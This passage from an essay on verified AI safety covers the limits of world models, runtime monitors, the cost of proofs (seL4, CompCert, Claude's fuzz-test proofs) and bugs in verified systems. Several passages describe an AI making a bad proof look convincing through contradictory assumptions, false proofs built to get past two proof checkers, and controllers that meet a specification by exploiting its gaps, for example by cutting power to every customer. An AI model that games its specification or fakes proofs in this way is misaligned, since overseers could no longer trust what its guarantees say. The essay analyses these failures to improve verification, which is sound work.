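Rain also lengthens the stopping distance of the car in front. The third row allows for this, and 63 metres is still far too short. The car in front may also have better tyres or be on a dry stretch of road. The last row covers a car that crashes into something solid and stops much faster than its brakes would allow. The rule doesn't account for this possibility because it is meant to ensure that a self-driving car doesn't cause an accident when other drivers behave within reasonable limits, not to prevent every accident involving the car.

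The rule is a clear improvement on the situation at Warsaw, because anyone who doubts the value of b can see where it enters and calculate what difference it makes. But somebody still has to choose that value. If b were fixed at 2, the car would stay more than six seconds behind the car in front, rather than the two that many drivers learn to leave, and even 2 is too high for ice. The car could instead estimate b as it drives, from the temperature and how much its tyres slip, but the estimation method would then become part of the trusted base.

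### How model error enters a guarantee

The following-distance rule gives a definite answer if its assumptions hold and no answer if they don't. With a probabilistic guarantee, we can calculate how much a slightly wrong model costs. Let p be the probability of harm over n steps according to the model, and q the true probability. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model's probability for any event in the next step is within δ of the true one. (Mathematicians call the largest such difference the total variation distance.) Then

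q ≤ p + nδ

To see why, suppose the model runs as a simulation alongside the real world, with the same AI system making the decisions in both. Because their probabilities differ by at most δ, we can pair their random outcomes so that the simulation and the world do the same thing at each step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as they have matched so far, the AI system has made the same observations in both and takes the same action. The probability that they diverge within n steps is therefore at most nδ. Harm can occur in the real world only if the simulation also ends in harm, which has probability p, or if the two have diverged.

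Suppose that a certificate limits the risk to one in a million over 1,000 steps, and that the model's error is at most one in 100,000 per step. The true risk is then at most

10⁻⁶ + 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1%

This is ten thousand times the certified risk. A better proof would hardly help, since reducing the certified risk to one in a billion would still leave the bound at 1%. To lower the bound to two in a million, the engineers would need a model whose error is at most one in a billion per step, which is very hard to establish from data. The simpler formula in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, (1 − ε)ⁿ, has the same weakness.

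The bound is pessimistic because it treats every difference between the model and the world as harmful. Many differences don't matter, and some make the model overstate the risk. So a bound of 1% means that the certificate can't rule out a risk that high, but the true risk may be much lower.

A more serious difficulty is that δ depends on what the AI system does. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. The robot trains mostly in the main corridor, then discovers a shortcut it has rarely visited. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the robot has never seen them there.

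Suppose that one training step in 10,000 takes place in the shortcut, where the model's probabilities are off by ten percentage points, and that the model is perfect elsewhere. Its average error is one in 100,000 per step, the same as in the example above. (The derivation also works with the average error along the route the robot actually takes.) Once the robot prefers the shortcut and spends a tenth of its time there, the average error is 1% per step. Over 1,000 steps nδ is then 10, which is useless as a bound because no probability is higher than 1.

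The robot's behaviour has changed, but the model hasn't. This is likely to happen whenever an AI system uses a model to search for good plans, because a plan that relies on one of the model's mistakes can look better than it is. By contrast, running a sorting function can't make its precondition less accurate.

Delgrange proposes that the agent re-estimate its model's error as its behaviour changes, and that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data about it. This seems right, but it is still only a research agenda. He acknowledges that current methods for estimating this error often assume that the data will stay the same or that the agent has already explored everything.

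### Sets of models and explicit ignorance

Proponents have several remedies for model error. One is to require the guarantee to hold for a whole set of models. If the set includes a correct model, δ is zero for that model and the certified risk is a true upper bound. For the following-distance rule, the set might include every value of b from 2 to 4. The shortest distance that is safe for all of them is the 129 metres required for b = 2, so the car has to leave that much even if the true value is higher.

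Delgrange describes safe policy improvement, which applies this idea to learning. The agent keeps every model consistent with its data so far, and accepts a new policy only if it can show that the policy is an improvement in all of them. Some of those models would include forklifts in the shortcut, so the robot would stay in the corridor until it knew more. The method works best on small problems that a program can write out as a table. It needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to general environments. It also guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than before, which isn't reassuring unless the old policy was safe.

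Engineers can also state explicitly what they don't know. In the 2026 version of Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA, Ammann calls for a modelling language that supports two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers could give each possibility a probability (Bayesian uncertainty), or list the possibilities without claiming to know how likely each one is (Knightian uncertainty).

Suppose that engineers use Bayesian uncertainty and reserve a probability of 1% for "none of our models is right". Even if the certified risk according to their models is one in a million, they can only guarantee that the overall risk is at most about 1%. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* presents this as an advantage, because the strength of the guarantee then reflects the reliability of the model. This seems right in principle, but the bound for an open environment may be too high to justify the effort of the proof. The engineers also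 have to estimate the 1%, which they cannot derive from a theorem.

Machine learning has a version of this problem. Dalrymple and his co-authors note that many learned models tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. In theory, an AI system could avoid this by weighing every possible explanation of its data, but the exact calculation usually takes far too long. Approximations improve with more computing power, but they still include only explanations that the modelling language can express.

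Another remedy is a conservative model, which allows for more than can really happen. But caution about one danger can increase another, as it did in the Warsaw accident. The software allowed reverse thrust only after firm evidence of a landing. This guarded against the reversers opening in flight, but it left the aircraft without them on a short, wet runway.

A conservative model might still have helped the designers. It would have included the case of an aircraft on the runway whose wheels are so lightly loaded and sliding that the landing-gear signals are the same as in flight. A rule that uses only those signals cannot allow braking in that case and forbid it in the air, so the attempted proof would have failed. The engineers would have learned that they needed another sensor or a stricter speed limit. But this works only if proofs fail rarely enough for people to investigate the failures,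 and in an open environment they may fail too often.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also responds to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans. The paper argues that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to do that, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible.

This argument is a good answer to the claim that the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict, but it is weaker as evidence that people can have the model they need. A plan can succeed if the AI system predicts what matters for that plan and corrects its mistakes along the way, whereas a verifier needs a model that is accurate for every action it might approve. The AI system's knowledge may also be spread across a neural network that nobody can read.

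### Monitors and safe modes

Even if nobody can be sure that the model of the environment is right, the system can check for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a backup controller when it detects them, as in ARIA's first design.

The flight recorder from Warsaw suggests how well this might work. The altimeter read zero when the right wheels touched down and never more than 2 feet over the next nine seconds. The nose wheel was down after three seconds. By then the pilots had tried the wheel brakes, and about a second later they selected full reverse thrust. These signals all suggested that the aircraft had landed, so a monitor that compared them with those from the landing gear could probably have raised an alarm within five seconds.

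In those five seconds the aircraft travelled 427 metres. The alarm would also have been useful only if there was something safe to do next. The Main Commission thought that the pilots could still have abandoned the landing and taken off again, but that option disappears as the runway runs out. For a monitor to prevent harm, the following must hold:

time to detect + time to switch + time to recover < time until harm

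Some false assumptions also can't be detected until it is too late. Hard braking shows how hard a car can brake, but cars seldom brake hard. If a car is following at 63 metres in the rain when an emergency stop shows that b is 2, the monitor correctly detects the false assumption, but the car needed a gap of 129 metres. It would need information about the road earlier, for example from a gentle test of the brakes or from cars ahead.

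A monitor also can't do much about small errors. With an error of one in 100,000 per step, the simulation and the world in the derivation above would match for all 1,000 steps at least 99% of the time, leaving a monitor nothing to detect. In the remaining cases, the first sign of trouble might be the accident. Monitors are much better at detecting large and lasting errors, such as a broken sensor or a change in traffic.

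Making a monitor more sensitive leads to more false alarms. If the system that balances the electricity grid acts every five seconds, and its monitor raises a false alarm once in 100,000 actions, the backup controller will take over unnecessarily about every six days. Each false alarm means paying for the backup's larger reserves.

### When the environment responds

A model that is accurate when engineers certify it can become false because the system works well. Suppose an AI system uses batteries to balance the grid so well that gas power stations hardly ever run, and their owners close them. The world model still lists the stations as reserves, so the next cold, windless week is more dangerous than the certificate implies. The engineers could add the owners' decisions to the model, but they would then have to model the electricity market as well as the grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*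 advises developers to assume that conditions will shift, because the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create new situations.

Other people also adapt to the system. The following-distance rule handles part of this well because B describes a car's brakes, not its driver's intentions. A driver who enjoys provoking self-driving cars still can't brake harder than the tyres allow. But drivers may learn that these cars always leave a large gap and start cutting into it. Each time, the self-driving car ends up too close to the car in front and has to fall back. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driver who cut in dangerously would be responsible for any resulting crash, so the guarantee would still hold even if there were more crashes.

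Limits on what other people can physically do therefore stay true for longer than assumptions about what they usually do. For an agent that works through email, it is hard to find a limit as useful as B, since a reader can respond to a message in almost any way.

Adaptation is a bigger problem when the other party is hostile. The bound q ≤ p + nδ treats the gap between the model and the world as random, but an attacker who finds a situation that the model gets wrong can cause it every time. An event that would occur naturally once in a million steps may then occur on the first step, and an average error measured before the attack does not measure this risk. The engineers would have to use a set of models that includes everything the attacker can do, as cryptographers try to.

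All these remedies work best when somebody has already identified the variable that matters. A set of models can include many values of b only because b appears in the formula. A model with no term for the grip of the road would give the same distance in all weathers, and adding more values for the other terms would not fix this. Reserving some probability for the unknown covers a missing variable only if the amount is large enough, and a monitor detects a missing variable only if that variable affects something a sensor measures in time.

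For a closed program, engineers can check that their model of the environment is complete, because the programming language and the interface determine everything the program can read. In an open environment, they can only report that nobody has found an omission yet. Aviation investigators find many omissions by studying accidents and near misses. This works well because airlines fly many nearly identical aircraft in similar ways, so lessons from one A320 apply to the others. Developers of a general-purpose agent would learn less from each accident, because the agent's next task may involve different people, tools and risks.

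## Whether the cost of verified software predicts the cost of verified AI safety

Until recently few software projects could afford formal verification, as Smith notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The expense comes from writing the specification, finding the proof, and updating both when the program or its surroundings change. AI has made proofs much cheaper, but that makes verified AI safety affordable only if proofs account for most of its cost.

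### What the seL4 kernel cost

The seL4 kernel, which kept the red team away from the flight controls in HACMS, is a well-documented example of how much work verification took when people wrote the proofs. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe the kernel at three levels of detail in *seL4*. The abstract specification sets out what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification, which a tool generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code is what runs on the machine. One proof shows that the executable specification does only what the abstract specification allows, and a second shows that the C code does only what the executable specification allows.

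The table gives the size of each part and the work it took. A person-year is one person's work for a year, and Isabelle is the program that checked the proofs.

| Part | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | About 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines | About 2 person-years |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated from the prototype | 3 person-months to set up the translator |
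| C code | 8,700 lines | About 2 person-months |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
| Proof from executable specification to C code | 55,000 lines | Less than 3 person-years |
| General proof tools and libraries | Most of the remaining 35,000 lines | About 9 person-years |

The abstract specification took four months and the proofs specific to seL4 took 11 years, so the specification took about 3% of the combined time. This understates the time spent on specification, because the first proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes concerned bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. The time spent on them is presumably counted as proof time.

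Most of the work on the first proof went into invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. A simple one is that only the idle thread is ever in the idle state. The team proved more than 150 invariants, most of which depend on others.

Klein and colleagues expected a second verified kernel to need only about 8 person-years, including 6 for the proof, because the tools now existed. That is twice their estimate for an ordinary kernel with no guarantee. They also cite a rule of thumb that a demanding industrial certification costs $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4. Their research group, Trustworthy Systems, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, which would come to $12.5 million even at $500,000 per person-year. So verification took more work than ordinary programming, but it was perhaps not expensive compared with other ways of getting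 high assurance.

The specification took little work partly because the designers could decide what the kernel was responsible for. For example, seL4 lets software outside the kernel decide how much memory each program gets, so the team had to prove only that the mechanism for handing out memory works, not that the other software uses it sensibly. A safety specification for an AI system has to cover whether the system's effects are acceptable, because that is the specification's purpose.

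CompCert, a verified C compiler, had a similar balance. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports 42,000 lines of Coq (a proof assistant since renamed Rocq) and about 3 person-years of work. The proof was 76% of the lines, the compiler's algorithms 14%, and formal descriptions of the programming languages 10%. By 2011 the totals had grown to 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, according to his talk *Verifying a compiler*.

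CompCert's main requirement is that a compiled program should behave like the original, so its specification mostly describes what programs in each language do. Leroy had language standards to compare his formal descriptions with, though he says perhaps the most delicate remaining issue is whether they agree with those standards and with common practice.

### Keeping a proof current

Klein and colleagues could not give a general figure for the effort needed to change verified code, but they describe several cases. Local optimizations took little effort to re-verify. A new system call that combined a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to fit into the proof. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months, and re-verifying the code took another 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the time they had spent on verification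 until then.

A change to less than 5% of the code in the seL4 kernel took about one person-year to re-verify. The seL4 team added a new kind of capability, which is a token that permits a program to do something. The new capability can be used once, to answer a message the program has just received. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on this. The new capabilities were created and deleted during ordinary messages, so some of those conditions no longer held. The team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

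A change to a world model could spread in the same way. If gas power stations close, engineers may have to delete only a few lines from the model of the electricity grid, but they have to recheck every proof that relied on the stations for reserve power. At seL4's rates, a team handling one change a month as large as the interrupt change would need 18 to 24 people working full time just to repair proofs.

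A proof can also stop working when nobody has touched the program. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, had verified some code for moving data in memory seven years earlier, using the language SPARK. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the proof tool could no longer prove it, because such tools search for proofs by rules of thumb that change between versions. He expected the repair to take several days of focused work and gave it to an AI agent instead. He thinks agents suit this job because SPARK code can record its specification and much of the reasoning behind the proof. (Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, a company with a commercial interest in SPARK.)

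AI is well suited to repairs like this because the specification stays the same and the tool rejects a repair that doesn't work. An outdated specification is harder to deal with because the proof still passes every check, as with the A320's braking software. An AI system that repairs broken proofs therefore has nothing to repair.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, announced that Anthropic's language model Claude had proved properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs use, for example to open images or decompress files. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, short programs that feed generated data into a library and report any crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project collects such tests for open-source software.

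A fuzz test already contains most of a specification. It fixes what counts as an input, which part of the library receives it, and what counts as a failure. If the test has run a billion times without trouble, we know that those billion inputs are harmless. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs make the same claim about all inputs up to a certain size:

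for every input x smaller than 64 MB, run(P, x) ends normally

P is the compiled program, including the library code that the test calls. "Ends normally" rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failures of assertions, which are checks that programmers have written into the code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no computer could try them all.

The proofs are about compiled code for RISC-V, a processor design, so unlike seL4's first proof, they don't assume that the compiler is correct. They do rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of how Linux behaves, and they assume a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. Claude wrote each proof in Rocq, whose proof-checking kernel accepted or rejected it. When Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and proved the property for the corrected version.

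Claude produced about 180 million lines of proof, as RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden bugs in software") reports. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, three times as many as the seL4 proof, but nobody has to read them. The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

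The guarantee covers 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. The libraries may have other bugs, and the proofs don't extend to versions compiled for the processors in most laptops and phones. Anthropic said it would publish specifications for targets Claude could not prove, so 239 is the number of successes, not attempts. Anthropic has invited others to check the results.

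Anthropic said the work took a few weeks, but the cost also depends on how many people worked on it. The announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), has 15 authors. If all of them had worked on nothing else for four weeks, that would be a little over one person-year, or not much more than a working day per entry point. This rough guess leaves out the price of computing and any earlier work on the tools and the model of the processor. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to lower the cost of verifying critical components considerably, which suggests that the present cost is not trivial.

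### What became cheap

Finding proofs clearly takes far less work than it used to. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described it as good at individual proof steps but still in need of an expert to manage it. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to write a machine-checked proof that mathematicians had been working on for years. Comparing those 11 days with the mathematicians' years is fairer than comparing seL4's 11 person-years with one day, because the theorem stays the same. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel always does what its specification describes, which is a far stronger claim than that it never crashes.

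We learn much less about the cost of specifications from the study with Theorem, because it needed hardly any new ones. The property it proved is so weak that an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy it. The property is also the same for every library, so it was written once and used 239 times. And programmers had already decided what to test. Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. For example, a test might compress a file, decompress it and assert that the result equals the original, and a proof would then cover that too. But the programmer who wrote the assertion would have supplied that specification.

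Another Anthropic experiment suggests how much it helps Claude to be told which rule to check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. Claude was given the faulty code but not the correction. In one method, it was asked to argue informally that the code was correct and look for the point where the argument failed. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers told it which rule to check, but 8 when it had to work out the rules from the code. In a second method, ordinary code review, an AI agent found 20 bugs with the rule and 11 without.

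The gap probably exaggerates the value of a specification. The researchers chose each rule knowing that the code broke it, so the rule also hinted at where to look. Several recent Claude models could also recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code, which may have raised the scores under both conditions. Even so, the experiment supports the idea that AI is now better at checking code against a stated rule than at discovering the rule.

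People who use Claude for proofs report a similar shift. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct used it to verify a cryptographic protocol. Most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which people had to review over dozens of rounds. Checking that the formal statements matched the intended claims could mean auditing a thousand lines. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand, so the total work fell even though specification made up a larger share of it.

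### Why the savings may not carry over

If proofs had required no work, seL4's specification and proofs would have taken four months instead of 11 years and four months. The saving would be only half if writing and validating the specification took half of the work, and a tenth if it took nine-tenths. Nobody seems to have measured this split for an AI system in an open environment. The seL4 figures are a poor guide because they come from a closed program whose designers could choose its specification.

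Software also comes with a lot of material that helps people and AI write specifications. Anthropic describes a Python bug-finding agent that starts by reading a function's signature (the inputs it accepts), its documentation and its existing tests. Engineers have comparable material for a power grid, such as limits on frequency and voltage. But no test reliably detects when an AI customer service agent leaves a customer with a false belief. The company might have a policy against misleading people and a file of old complaints, but someone would have to turn them into conditions a computer can detect.

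A fuzz test works well as a specification because a crash is obvious. Some harms from AI agents are nearly as easy to recognize, such as deleting a database or making a payment to an account that isn't on an approved list. The bounded proofs about permissions already cover these harms. So the easiest specifications to write for an agent are likely to be those that need the least knowledge of the world.

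The specification for an open setting would also need frequent revision. A processor's basic instructions stay the same for years, and an engineer can look them up, but customers find new ways to cheat, companies change their rules, and other AI agents enter the market. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz points out that even for ordinary applications, designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using them. Faster proofs shorten only the second part of each revision, when the system is proved again. Before that, someone has to notice that the world has changed, rewrite the environment assumptions and have people validate them. If three people each need a week to review a revision, monthly revisions take 36 person-weeks of review a year.

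Some designs for AI safety also need new proofs continually. A kernel needs one proof for each version and can then run for years, but Omohundro's gatekeepers would require a proof for every action an AI system proposes. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype, gives some idea of how much work proofs on demand can take. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), this takes about 72 times as much work per graphics chip as running the model alone, and checking the proof for a reply of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 17 seconds. FlashProve uses a different kind of proof and doesn't show whether the reply is safe, so a gatekeeper's proofs could take much less work. But that work would be repeated for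 every action, and a controller that acts every five seconds could not wait 17 seconds for a check.

### Why they may carry over after all

A world model may be expensive to write, but many systems could share it. Nearly half of the effort on seL4's proof went into general tools and libraries. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later work that built on the first proof to show that the kernel enforces access control and that the compiled code matches the C code. In Anthropic's study, all the proofs used the same kind of model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. All car manufacturers could likewise use one model of how cars brake on wet roads and split the cost of testing it.

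Reuse works best for the parts of the world that stay the same from place to place. The equations for power lines are the same in Poland and Portugal, but the power stations and customers' habits differ. A mistake in a shared model also affects everyone who uses it. If every manufacturer assumed that cars can always brake at 4 m/s², a wet day would make all their guarantees false at once. But people are more likely to notice a mistake in a widely used model, and one correction would fix it for everyone.

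Making proofs less work can also make the specification less work. Engineers often have to choose between a detailed model that is hard to get right and a loose one, like the 3-gigawatt allowance for kettles, that makes the proof harder to find. When proofs took years of expert work, engineers had a strong reason to prefer whichever model made the proof easy. If AI does the proving, they can choose the model that is easiest to validate. This doesn't help when the loose model allows a situation in which the system would fail, because then no proof exists.

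Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that if verification becomes vastly cheaper, people can verify much more software. For AI safety, being able to try many specifications for the same system may matter more. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years per proof, proofs for 20 rival specifications would take 220 person-years. If each took a few days of computing, engineers could check whether the grid stays stable when demand rises by 2, 3 or 4 gigawatts in five minutes, with and without the loss of the largest power station. Suppose the proof succeeds at 3 gigawatts, but at 3.5 the verifier finds a case in which the grid fails. The engineers would then need to find out whether demand could ever rise by 3.5 gigawatts in five minutes, and they could start with records of past demand.

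Someone who tries hundreds of specifications and keeps the ones with proofs will tend to keep weak ones, because they are easier to prove. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided this problem because other people had written the fuzz tests, for another purpose, before the proofs began. When Claude found a bug, it changed the program and left the property unchanged. For an AI system in an open environment, a developer under pressure could assume a smaller rise in demand, or a more honest customer, until the proof succeeded. One safeguard would be to set the requirement before the search starts and publish the failed specifications along with the successful one.

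## Whether specification errors take the same form

Once a checker has accepted a proof, any remaining fault must lie in something the proof relies on but doesn't prove. People have searched several verified programs for such faults, and the results suggest what might go wrong with a verified AI system. Such a system might also exploit a fault that an ordinary program would not.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

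Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and uses a protocol to keep them consistent. These protocols are hard to implement because servers can crash and messages can be delayed, duplicated or lost.

The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, looking for assumptions that might be false, and wrote tests to check their suspicions. They also built a fuzzer that reordered and duplicated network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious operating system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They searched for more than eight months, and specifically looked for mistakes in the protocols.

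They found 16 bugs, but none of them was in a protocol:

- Two were in specifications.
- Three were in verification tools.
- Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of these made servers crash or hang.

For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. But finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after such a long search is good evidence that the proofs worked.

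The faulty parts typically contain only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of what the proofs rely on. But the researchers did not look for bugs in the operating system or hardware, so their study doesn't show how many were there.

One of the tool bugs made the proofs worthless whenever it occurred. IronFleet's build program read only the first message in the verifier's output, which gave the number of errors. If the prover crashed, a later message reported the crash, but the build program never reached it and would report that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false. The mathematical core of the verifier was not at fault.

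### A compiler and a compression library

An earlier study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), found a similar pattern in CompCert, the verified C compiler. The researchers wrote a tool that generates random C programs, compiled each program with several compilers, and compared the results. A compiler that disagreed with the others was probably wrong.

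"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found over three years. Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. This included CompCert, but its bugs were in parts that had not been proved correct. By the time they finished the paper, the researchers could find no code-generation bugs in CompCert's latest version.

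Both studies concern software that experts verified by hand. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, in Lean. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, summed up the achievement as "Not tested. Proved." One of the main theorems covers all data smaller than a gigabyte and every compression level:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

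Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this equation, but lean-zip has other theorems about the compression format.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher asked a Claude agent to attack the library. He first removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might have given up if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried nearly 106 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

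Both bugs involve a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gives an enormous size for the contents. Nobody had proved any theorems about the code that reads these headers. It uses the size without checking it and requests more memory than the computer has, so the program crashes.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. But a 64-bit number wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if the header claims 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the calculation is

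24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23

The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads in as much data as the file supplies, so it can overwrite adjacent memory. Every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works correctly.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

In Fonseca's study, the serious tool bugs were outside the core of the verifier. But in the summer of 2026, people found bugs in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks finished proofs.

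On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. It has been open for nearly a century, and Kumar's work did not settle it. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he had found a bug in Lean's kernel and used it to publicize his company, which relies on a different proof checker.

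skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes an account of the cause. When the kernel processed certain definitions of data types, some of their parameters dropped out of an intermediate version, so the kernel never checked them. By putting nonsense there, someone could prove "false", from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report on 28 July.

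The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda did check the parameters, but that version had an unrelated bug, which its developers had just fixed. Whoever or whatever constructed the proof had used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, and had put it in a place that Lean's kernel did not check. The two failures were therefore not independent, as with the two landing conditions at Warsaw. Two checkers are unlikely to accept the same false proof by accident, but someone can design a proof to get past both.

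Lean (2026) adds that the bug could get past comparator, the tool it recommends for checking proofs that may be meant to deceive. Lean (2026) also reports fixing, six days earlier, a separate kernel bug that could not get past comparator, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented an implausibly short proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up text.

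Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found bugs like Lean's in Isabelle, which checked the seL4 proofs, and in many other proof assistants. These bugs are easier to repair than most specification errors. A checker is a closed program, so developers can fix it once and recheck all the old proofs.

### Four kinds of error

The bugs in verified software fall into four kinds, and each has a counterpart in AI safety.

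An **omitted requirement** is something that people want but nobody wrote down. IronFleet's clients may send a request again if they get no reply, so its code recognizes duplicates and carries out each request only once. The specification did not require this, so the program still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not count it as a bug. Similarly, an AI system that schedules hospital appointments might have to give every patient a slot with the right specialist. If nobody wrote that urgent cases come first, it could offer someone with a suspected tumour a slot in three years.

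A **vacuous statement** holds whatever the system does. Chapar came with an example program in which a user uploads a photo and then writes a post about it. Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. But after finding the post, the program checked for the post again instead of the photo, so the check always passed. For an electricity grid, "no line goes live while a technician is touching it" is vacuous if the world model doesn't include technicians.

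Contradictory assumptions are worse because they make every statement vacuous. Suppose one part of a world model assumes at least 40 working power stations and another assumes at most 30. No world fits both, so W, S ⊢ R holds for any controller and any requirement. Rute (2025), in a forum for Lean users, mentions inconsistent assumptions as a simple way for an AI system to make a bad proof look convincing, though he says such tricks have been rare so far.

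A **false environment assumption** is a mistake about the system's surroundings. Verdi's developers assumed every entry in the log on a server's disk would be complete. If a server crashed while writing an entry, it would find half an entry when it restarted, and crash again. An AI agent that pays a company's bills might likewise assume its records are complete. If something interrupts it after it pays a supplier but before it records the payment, it will pay the supplier twice.

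A **mismatch between the proved model and the running system** is a mistake about the system itself. Verdi has a verified function that lists the requests a slow server has missed. The function calls itself once for each request, which is harmless in mathematics but uses memory on a real computer. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The bugs in Lean's runtime and kernel also belong here, because in both cases a running program's behaviour did not match the theory. An AI counterpart is a proof in which a grid controller decides instantly, when the real one may take 20 seconds on a busy computer and act on old readings.

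Specification errors take much the same form in both fields, but they will probably make up a larger share of the errors in AI safety. Only 2 of the 16 bugs in Fonseca's study were in specifications. An AI safety specification has to cover far more of what people want, so there are many more chances to leave something out.

### Keeping power lines from overloading

A specification for the grid could start with "no power line is overloaded". If f(l, t) is the power flowing through line l at time t, and c(l) is the most that the line can safely carry, the requirement is

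|f(l, t)| ≤ c(l) for every line l and every time t

A controller can satisfy this by disconnecting every customer. No power flows, so no line is overloaded.

The missing clause is that customers get the electricity they want. If s(i, t) is the power that customer i receives and d(i, t) is the power that customer i demands, we could add

s(i, t) = d(i, t) for every customer i and every time t

This rules out the blackout, but now no controller can meet the specification. If a storm brings down the only line to a village, the villagers will lose power whatever the controller does. So the engineers might instead require that customers as a whole receive at least 99% of the electricity they demand over a year.

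The specification also doesn't restrict which customers the controller leaves without power. With a million customers of equal demand, it can leave the same 10,000 without power all year. These would probably be people at the ends of long lines, who are expensive to supply. The engineers could respond by limiting how long any one customer may be without power.

If the controller can also change prices, the specification has a further gap, because people demand less electricity when it costs more. A family that turns off its heating after a tenfold price rise has still received all the electricity it demanded. To close the gap, the engineers would have to specify what price is fair and how much electricity the family would want at that price.

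In the sorting example, one extra clause was enough. Here each added clause makes the specification cover more of the world, from power lines to customers, fairness between customers, and what people can afford. Grid engineers would spot most of these gaps, and regulators already have rules about some of them. Both are more likely to miss a gap that no human operator would have thought of exploiting.

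### Systems that search for gaps

A gap in the specification of an ordinary program often does no harm. IronFleet's specification allowed the program to carry out a request twice, but its developers had written code to prevent this. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified part can fail only if its developers make a mistake in the code and another in the specification or tools that happens to hide it.

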